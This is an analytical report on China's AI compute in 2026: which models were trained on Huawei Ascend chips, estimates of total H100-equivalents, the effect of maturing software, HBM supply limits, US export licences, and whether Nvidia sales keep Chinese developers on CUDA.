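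DeepSeek also warned that V4's throughput would be limited until Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped at scale in the second half of the year (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). If it didn't have enough of these chips to serve the model comfortably in April, it can hardly have used them for months of pre-training before that. It could have used older 910-series chips, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

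### The leaked investor transcript

Liang Wenfeng's comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips comes from a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's private investor meeting in July 2026. He reportedly also said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused a funding round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. This suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine, but it doesn't confirm each number. Even if the 16,000 figure is right, an allocation is a promise of chips that may not have arrived yet.

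Pre-training a model like V4-Pro on 16,000 chips would take about 66 days, with a range of 44 to 196. This estimate scales Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's figure of 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs to a smaller training run and a smaller cluster. It assumes that DeepSeek used 35 trillion tokens, in which case V4-Pro would need about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly as many as LongCat.

So DeepSeek might be able to pre-train a future model on this allocation if it could spare the chips for at least two months. But the transcript isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4, because Liang was talking about the 950 series, which arrived too late for that model.

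The allocation seems better suited to serving users and post-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a fleet of this size, running mostly V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. They estimate demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. DeepSeek could use the remaining capacity for a lot of post-training, since most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text.

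### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend

News of the Huawei-led team's post-training of V4-Pro came on 5 June, six weeks after the model's release. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Huawei worked with three research institutions in Shenzhen and that the team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The article doesn't name DeepSeek as a partner. Its source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in the success of local organisations.

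The team described the work as "full-parameter" post-training, which means it updated all of the model's weights. Many teams save memory by freezing the model and training a small add-on. A common way of updating every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its correction and the optimizer's records. For 1.6 trillion weights, that comes to about 26 trillion bytes. A thousand 910Cs have 128 trillion bytes of memory, which is enough for this and for intermediate results.

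The cluster is very small compared with what pre-training requires. If its chips did useful work at 20% of their peak rate, it would complete about 9 × 10²² operations in a week, or 1% of LongCat's total. The experiment tested the connection between serving and training code on a very large model that this team had not helped design, but it didn't test whether thousands of chips can work together for weeks.

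### Xing 4 and the smaller runs

The most important training run disclosed since August is China Telecom's. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a November report from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pre-training a model with 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. The lab has also released a 29-billion-weight model that it says it trained entirely on Ascend, and is now training models with more than a trillion weights.

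China Telecom says which chip and how many cards it used, which Meituan's model card doesn't, but not how many tokens it trained on or how long the run took. An analyst can therefore check only whether such a run would be feasible. If each card delivered 67 trillion useful operations a second, as LongCat's chips apparently did, the cluster would process about 460 billion tokens a day. Training on ten trillion tokens would take about three weeks, so the claim is plausible. A run of that length would be a tenth the size of LongCat's.

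The report is more useful on software. On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, with texts of 262,144 tokens, a training step originally took 36.4 seconds. The engineers cut this in three stages:

| Change | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 36.4 s |
| Stop splitting the model into successive stages, so that no chip waits for the line to fill | 31.8 s |
| Let one chip do each large optimizer calculation, where several had repeated it | 28.9 s |
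| Calculate part of the attention mechanism's corrections earlier | 24.5 s |

Together these changes made training 1.49 times as fast on the same hardware. Each step covered 16 texts, or 4.2 million tokens, so by the usual shortcut the final speed was only about 17 trillion operations a second per processor, or 5% of the peak. This understates the work the processors did, because the shortcut doesn't count choosing which earlier tokens to attend to, which took more than half of the computing time in one layer's forward pass. The figure is also a poor guide to speed in the main part of pre-training, which labs usually do with much shorter texts.

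A delay that hardly matters in a small test can hold up a whole production cluster, so small clusters can be a poor guide to large ones. The lab's engineers also found that reserving separate processor cores on each server for training and for background tasks raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5% to 10% on 8,192.

Hygon, like Huawei, supplies chips used for training. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 Hygon K100s. The team needed help from engineers at Sugon, which supplies the machines, and had to patch individual operators. Together, the 224 chips have the peak throughput of about 44 Nvidia H100s, so the run shows little more than that Hygon's software can handle a modest training job.

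*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* lists five models, including a preview of LongCat 2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The other three are Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image, ModelBest's BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World. These three show that more Chinese labs are moving some training to domestic chips, but they are specialised projects and provide much less evidence than LongCat about pre-training a large general model.

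### The claims side by side

| Model | Phase | Chips | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei | Strong on the run itself, with MFU and speed published, but the seller trained its own model |
| LongCat 2.0 | Pre-training and post-training | More than 50,000, probably Ascend 910C processors | Meituan and its launch statement | Fairly strong: a customer's claim, and the arithmetic fits |
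| Xing 4, 285 billion weights | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | *TeleChat to Xing4* | Fairly strong, but no token count or length |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Training of an image model | 224 Hygon K100s | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* | Fairly strong, for a small job |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, outside team | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Shenzhen government, in Feng | Moderate: feasible, but no benchmarks |
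| DeepSeek V4-Flash | An unspecified part of training | Ascends, number unknown | Huawei, in The Daily Star | Weak for pre-training |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Pre-training | Undisclosed; Nvidia, according to US officials | No claim by DeepSeek | None for Chinese chips |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training, failed | Ascends, number unknown | Press reports | Moderate that it failed, weak on why |

LongCat 2.0 is the best model in the table for which there is good evidence of pre-training on Chinese chips. In Meituan's own tests it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (杨). It did worse in other areas. TechRadar reports that Meituan admits the model trails GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Tabbit lists web research, graduate-level science questions and following instructions among its weak areas.

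LongCat looks weaker on independent benchmarks. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say these place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading American models of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then.

A model's quality also depends on its data, design and post-training, so the chips should not be blamed for the whole gap. LongCat and V4-Pro have the same total size and almost the same number of active weights, but their developers differ in much more than hardware. The choices of the strongest Chinese labs are better evidence about the chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

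## Revising estimates of China's total AI compute

Chinese companies use four kinds of AI chip: foreign chips bought legally, smuggled foreign chips, chips made in China, and foreign chips rented in data centres abroad. Better Chinese software makes only the Chinese-made chips more productive. To judge how much this should raise an estimate of the national total, an analyst first needs to know how much compute each kind contributes, and for some kinds the published figures differ by a factor of two or more.

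Most analysts add up China's AI compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For chips without 8-bit support, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares the 16-bit peaks. On this scale a Huawei 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, an Ascend 950 as about half, and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15. The unit ignores memory and software, so it measures only theoretical performance.

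### The parts and their ranges

The fullest published count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 newsletter article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Part | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on indictments and press reports |
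| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the parts |

The range for the total comes from adding the four estimates' low ends and high ends separately. That would be right only if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

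A companion article in ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing China's AI workloads need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until both had finished. Still, the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Because the estimates are so uncertain, their agreement to the first decimal place is partly luck.

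A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the total is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk gets for the three parts inside China. If they are 8-bit operations, the total is equivalent to half as many H100s.

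Legal purchases are the easiest part of the total to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. H20s make up almost half of this part. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Measuring H20s in H100-equivalents understates their usefulness. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models for users, because its memory is fast.

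### Why estimates of Huawei's output were so far apart

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in the table, with about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip arm is second, with only 70,500 H100-equivalents. The estimate for domestic chips therefore depends mostly on how many Ascends Huawei has made, and the forecasts for 2025 were badly wrong.

McGuire lists several forecasts of China's AI chip production in 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would run out of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips.

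Foreign parts probably explain much of the gap. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs at two dies each. Chinese firms had also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. An estimate of what China could make by itself would therefore have been much lower than an estimate of what Huawei could assemble with these parts.

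Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship, but Huawei's expected revenue gives a reason for some doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies an average price of $8,000 if Huawei sells 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the better version of the 950. The difference could arise because half of the chips are the cheaper version and Huawei keeps some for its own data centres, but the revenue would also be consistent with fewer chips.

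A chip that has left the factory may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not start operating until around May 2026. The whole site now has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, an estimate based partly on a report that chips and servers fill 76% of the rack space in the area. Counts of chips made will exceed counts of chips installed in data centers, especially when output is growing quickly.

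### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips have no published sales figures, so analysts have to estimate how many there are from what journalists and prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways.

One method uses evidence from outside China. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases: servers from the American company Supermicro, and chips that seem to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The estimate depends heavily on this share. If investigators have confirmed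 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI's median from this method is 530,000.

The other method estimates sales on the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be as few as 200 or as many as 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

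That is nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's 452,000, although the two sources' chip counts are much closer, at 466,000 and 378,000. They disagree mainly about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and both the Supermicro indictment and reports from Chinese dealers support this. The higher figure therefore seems better founded, but a single new case can change either estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

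Customs records provide a rough independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of this size from one country is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands.

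Rented chips are the most uncertain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk added up known projects, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to account for projects it had missed. It doubts that Chinese labs can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, and an engineer in Beijing can start the run and wait for it to finish. A reader made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

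### Why market shares can't replace a count of chips

Banks and market research firms usually publish shares of the Chinese market, which can look very different from the figures above. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. Chinese chip companies would have 56%, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies would make up the other 23%. Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia's share to drop from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware.

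These shares describe what Chinese customers buy in a year. They are a poor guide to the chips already in use, since a company that stops buying from Nvidia still has the Nvidia chips it bought before. They also leave out rented chips and probably most smuggled ones. Even shares for the same year can be hard to reconcile. TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers 34% in 2025, while the analyst in Kok and colleagues' article gave Nvidia alone 55%. This may be partly because one figure is a share of servers and the other a share of chips. Anyone who took TrendForce's 79% for Chinese designs as the domestic share of China's compute would greatly overestimate what better software can add.

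Epoch AI's counts also differ in coverage. Its database of chip owners leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure is at least about an eighth, but it includes chips in other countries.

### An estimate for the end of 2026

Combining published estimates gives a rough total of 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, 45% of it Chinese-made. Adding Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 to ChinaTalk's 904,000 gives 1.78 million for Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 replaces ChinaTalk's number for smuggled chips. Legal purchases stay at 460,000 because very few new chips have arrived. Rented compute stays at 1.03 million, close to what the Institute for Progress had expected for the end of the year.

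This estimate does not account for chips smuggled during 2026, the year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors, or chips that have burned out. It also counts Ascend chips that have not yet been installed in a data centre. Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so 45% is more reliable as "somewhat under half" than as an exact number.

### What better software adds to the total

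Suppose Chinese-made chips provide a share *s* of China's effective compute, and better software multiplies what they deliver by *m*. The rest of the total doesn't change, so the total is multiplied by

1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

An analyst who multiplied the whole 3.9 million by *m* would be treating every Nvidia chip as if it ran CANN.

The share *s* must be measured in effective compute, and it is lower than the share of peak compute because the Chinese chips' software is worse. For example, suppose 45 of 100 units of peak compute are Chinese-made. If immature software means that the Chinese chips deliver only two thirds as much of their peak as Nvidia's do, those 45 units count as 30. The effective total is then 30 + 55 = 85, and *s* is 30/85, or 35%. Fully mature software (*m* = 1.5) would raise the 30 units to 45 and the total to 100, an increase of 18%.

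The table shows the calculation for this case and two others. Its multipliers are within the range suggested by measured improvements and the remaining room for improvement.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made share of peak compute | 32% | 45% | 61% |
| Where the share comes from | ChinaTalk's count | Estimate for the end of 2026 | The same estimate without rented chips |
| Software multiplier, *m* | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
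| Share of effective compute today, *s* | 28% | 35% | 41% |
| Rise in the total | 6% | 18% | 51% |

The high case requires that Ascend's current software be so bad that fixing it would more than double what the chips deliver, and that the November 2026 rule on remote access end all renting of chips abroad. Losing the rented chips would itself remove about a quarter of China's peak compute. Even after a 51% rise from that lower base, China would have less compute than if it had kept the rented chips and its software had matured.

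In the high case, *s* must be lower than the chips' 61% share of peak compute. Worse software allows a larger *m* but also means a smaller *s*, because the chips deliver less now. A multiplier as large as 2.25 is possible only if they deliver little today, so they can't also make up 61% of what China's chips now deliver. Putting 61% into the formula gives a rise of 76%, which exaggerates the high case.

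All three cases assume the Nvidia chips' software doesn't change. They also apply one multiplier to all Chinese-made chips, although improvements to Huawei's CANN don't help Alibaba's or Cambricon's chips, which use their own software. This simplification matters little for now because Huawei's chips make up nearly 90% of the Chinese-made portion in the middle case.

### How a modest rise can double training

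If total computing power rises by a sixth or a third, the amount available for training can rise by a much larger proportion, because serving users takes up a large share of the total and companies can't easily cut that share.

Suppose a country has Nvidia chips that deliver 100 units of compute and domestic chips that could deliver 100 but deliver only 50 because of bad software. Its users need 100 units of inference. The domestic chips provide 50 of these and Nvidia chips the other 50, which leaves 50 units of Nvidia compute for training. If the software matures and the domestic chips deliver their full 100, they can handle all the inference, and all 100 units of Nvidia compute are free for training.

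| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 100 | 100 |
| Domestic chips | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 200 |
| Needed for users | 100 | 100 |
| Left for training | 50 | 100 |

In this scenario, China's total AI compute rises by a third and its training compute doubles, even though no models are trained on domestic chips. The software for those chips therefore doesn't need to be good enough for pre-training. It only has to pass the easier tests for inference, which Ascend's software already does for several large models.

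The effect is largest when training gets only a small share of total compute. In the middle case above, effective compute rises from 85 to 100 units. If serving users takes 50 units, the compute left for training rises from 35 to 50, or by 43%. If serving users takes 70, it doubles from 15 to 30.

Companies would not put all the extra capacity into training. Demand for AI services in China exceeds supply, so they might use much of it to serve more customers. If demand in the example rose from 100 to 130 units when capacity became available, training would grow from 50 to 70. If demand rose to 150, training would stay at 50.

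The freed chips also have to be good for training. H20s are much better at inference than at training, so a sensible company would keep using them for inference. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots, and Nvidia doesn't service them, which makes it harder to build a large cluster. The rented chips are the most modern, but the US government has just made them harder to get. The company with spare Ascends also may not be the one with Nvidia chips running inference, in which case the two companies would have to rent capacity to each other or move customers between them.

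Even a nearly correct estimate of China's total compute can therefore be a poor guide to how much its best labs can train. To estimate that, an analyst needs to know what share of the good Nvidia chips is currently serving users, and no public source reports this share.

### A one-off gain against continuous growth

Software can close the gap between a chip's actual and potential performance only once, while the supply of chips keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. At that rate, growth by a factor *f* takes 9 × log₂(*f*) months, so a 1.5-fold gain from software equals 5.3 months of growth in supply.

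That would be the value of a 1.5-fold increase in China's whole total. In the middle case, the 1.5 multiplier applies only to Chinese-made chips, so the total rises by 18%, which is worth two months. The low case is worth about three weeks and the high case between five and six months. If the software takes two years to mature, the capacity sold worldwide each quarter will have grown about sixfold by the time these gains arrive.

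The comparison has two limits. First, better software also gets more computing out of every Ascend that Huawei makes afterwards, so China keeps the gain, though it doesn't compound. Second, the nine-month rate is for the whole world, and China's supply is growing more slowly. The number of chips Huawei makes nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but its production in H100-equivalents grew by only about two thirds, because much of the new production is the 950, which has a lower peak than the 910C. At that pace, a factor of 1.5 from software equals nine or ten months of Huawei's growth. Software therefore looks more important to a Chinese planner trying to increase domestic computing power than to an American official tracking the gap between the two countries.

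H100-equivalents may also understate how fast inference capacity is growing in the rest of the world. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak compute grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips have better memory and interconnects.

### Whether there are enough chips for software to matter

How much software affects China's total compute depends on what is stopping companies from using more Chinese chips. In early 2025, better software could have put many idle Ascends to use without any new production. Today buyers want more Ascends than Huawei can deliver, despite the chips' software problems, so better software would get more out of each chip but would not increase the number they receive.

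The number of AI chips China can make depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei could get millions of dies from at most 20,000 wafers a month. It conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Phones and other products compete for that capacity, but wafers are still much less scarce than HBM.

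Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the chips' memory. The last column converts Epoch's chip counts to compute using the peak rates given above.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | about 330,000 |
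| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | about 40,000 |

The foreign stockpile is running out, and without it Huawei would lose the 910Cs, which account for more than a third of the year's computing power. To make up for the loss, software would have to make the remaining chips 1.6 times as productive, a gain as large as the biggest improvement in MFU that Huawei has reported.

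Chinese memory makers are supposed to fill the gap. CXMT, the largest of them, could start about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the output. On these assumptions, the computing power that Huawei can build with Chinese HBM alone grows from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028. This eightfold increase is far larger than any plausible software multiplier, so an error in the forecasts would probably matter more than any change to CANN.

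China's HBM ramp may be behind schedule. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high, or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders can't identify.

Huawei also seems to be planning on foreign memory for its next generation of chips. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by The Information, which found that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling HBM to China, but the rules judge a package by its processor, so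 smugglers have packaging firms attach HBM to processors too weak for any data centre to want. Couriers take the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops heat them until the memory comes off. Many of the stacks crack or warp in the process.

A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks. If a unit is one stack, the four would cost $16,000, most of what Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for. The report quoting the broker relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but a customer who has to pay such prices is clearly short of memory.

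The price also casts doubt on part of Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI estimated smuggled HBM from unusually high revenue at two distributors, converted at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. If the distributors charged about $4,000 per stack, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory, and most of the 80,000 chips in the last row would drop out of the estimate. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative.

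Huawei may eventually overcome the HBM shortage by designing its own memory. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice the data-connection density of the memory that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Huawei will present it at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. But a design can be presented years before it is manufactured, and the article does not indicate how close Huawei is to mass production, so the design should not change compute estimates for 2026 or 2027.

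### Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved

The largest possible near-term change to the total would come from chips imported under US export licences, not from Chinese software or factories. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential records of export licences for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000.

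According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the Bureau granted the licences between December 2025 and May 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
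| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the chips. The number 75,000 comes up so often that it looks like a limit on what each buyer can get from each supplier, though Tencent and ByteDance could get twice as many by buying from both suppliers.

The tables date from 11 May 2026 and mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped", so an analyst who added 879,000 chips to China's stock would be counting approvals as deliveries. Later evidence suggests that few of the chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments of H200s had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, and Beijing has reportedly held up some 600,000 in Hong Kong. The number to add for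 now is therefore close to zero, with a note to check Nvidia's and AMD's next accounts, because the records can't rule out deliveries after May.

The approvals are still useful for a scenario. If the 879,000 chips are all in the H200's class, they are worth at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Their delivery would raise the estimate for the end of 2026 by 22%, while fully mature Chinese software would raise it by 18% in the middle case. Delivery of all 3.4 million would raise it by at least 87%. The Nvidia chips among them could immediately run the CUDA code that Chinese labs already have, while AMD's chips need AMD's own software.

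Imports on that scale would reduce the effect of Chinese software on the total. With the approved chips included, the Chinese-made share of peak compute would fall from 45% to 37%, and the same software multiplier of 1.5 would add 14% instead of 18%. If Beijing blocks the imports and Washington cuts off access to rented chips, the Chinese-made share rises and each improvement in CANN adds more to the total.

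## Whether selling Nvidia chips keeps developers on CUDA

An imported Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is in use. People who favour the sales accept this because they think Chinese developers with Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA, and that Huawei will then lack the users it needs to improve its own software.

### The case for selling and its four premises

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press in 2026 that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes the interview, in which he puts national security first but also wants the United States to "maximize our exports." Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to the American technology stack. David Sacks, then the White House's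 AI adviser, argued the same month that a ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, which Huawei could use to grow and then compete abroad.

Lutnick's version needs four things to be true:

1. Beijing lets companies buy the chips.
2. Labs that have Nvidia chips neglect domestic ones.
3. Leaving CUDA stays expensive.
4. Washington can use the dependence that results.

If the aim is only to keep Huawei small, as in Sacks's version, the first two premises are enough and no threat is needed.

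### Beijing decides how many chips get in

Events have gone against the first premise. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. In December 2025, Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence, and Beijing has since reportedly held up H200s that Washington had licensed. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, traces the policy to the American ban on the weaker H20 earlier in 2025. The ban alarmed Beijing, and officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips. When Washington allowed the H200, Nvidia shipped only small batches, which brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of its financial year.

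Even if Beijing relaxed its limits on Nvidia purchases, it would still decide how many chips to admit and who got them. It could admit enough H200s to relieve the worst shortage in training while reserving other work for Huawei's Ascend chips. China would gain computing power and Huawei would keep its customers. The sales most likely to go through are therefore the ones that would help least with Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers on CUDA.

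Market shares seem to offer a simple way to check who is winning, but the published ones disagree. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count but that Ascend should already have overtaken it on the data Huawei could collect. His words are in a transcript published by Wallstreetcn (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for January to June:

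| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | up from more than 300,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | – | 7% | – |
| Cambricon | – | 5% | – |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | – | 4% | – |
| Hygon | – | 3% | – |

By IDC's count, Huawei's claim was false for the first half of the year. It may have become true by September, since the two companies were moving quickly in opposite directions.

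IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips is odd, however. Mujtaba reports in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* that Huang has said Nvidia's share is zero, and very few of the chips can have been H200s. IDC may be counting weaker data-centre cards, or chips that reached China through other companies. If all of them were as weak as the H20, they would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents to the legal purchases and raise the estimate of China's total compute by less than 3%. The increase would be larger if the chips were more powerful.

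These shares don't measure what developers would choose, because Washington restricts what Nvidia can sell, Beijing restricts what Chinese companies can buy, and Huawei sells everything it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will supply about 86% of Chinese demand by 2030, which is mostly a forecast of what the two governments will do.

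### Labs that have Nvidia chips keep a second stack anyway

The second premise was reasonably accurate for China until early 2025. Nvidia chips were on sale, and Huawei's Ascend chips were the most likely to sit idle. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its R2 run on Ascends failed. Labs preferred chips that worked, so a steady supply of Nvidia chips probably reduced the number of Huawei users.

The large Chinese companies have since learned to support both stacks. Tencent said in September 2025 that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware (Semafor). DeepSeek went further with V4, according to an early 2026 Reuters report, by giving Huawei and other Chinese chip makers several weeks of early access to the model and withholding that access from Nvidia and AMD. This did Nvidia little harm, since its chips also ran V4 on launch day, but the head start helps explain why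 Huawei had optimized support ready that day.

These labs have not given up Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg article from September, reports that frontier Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run them. A lab that trains entirely on Nvidia chips but keeps a tested Ascend version of its code has much less to fear from losing CUDA than one that has never tried to port anything, so counting a lab's chips can overstate its dependence on Nvidia.

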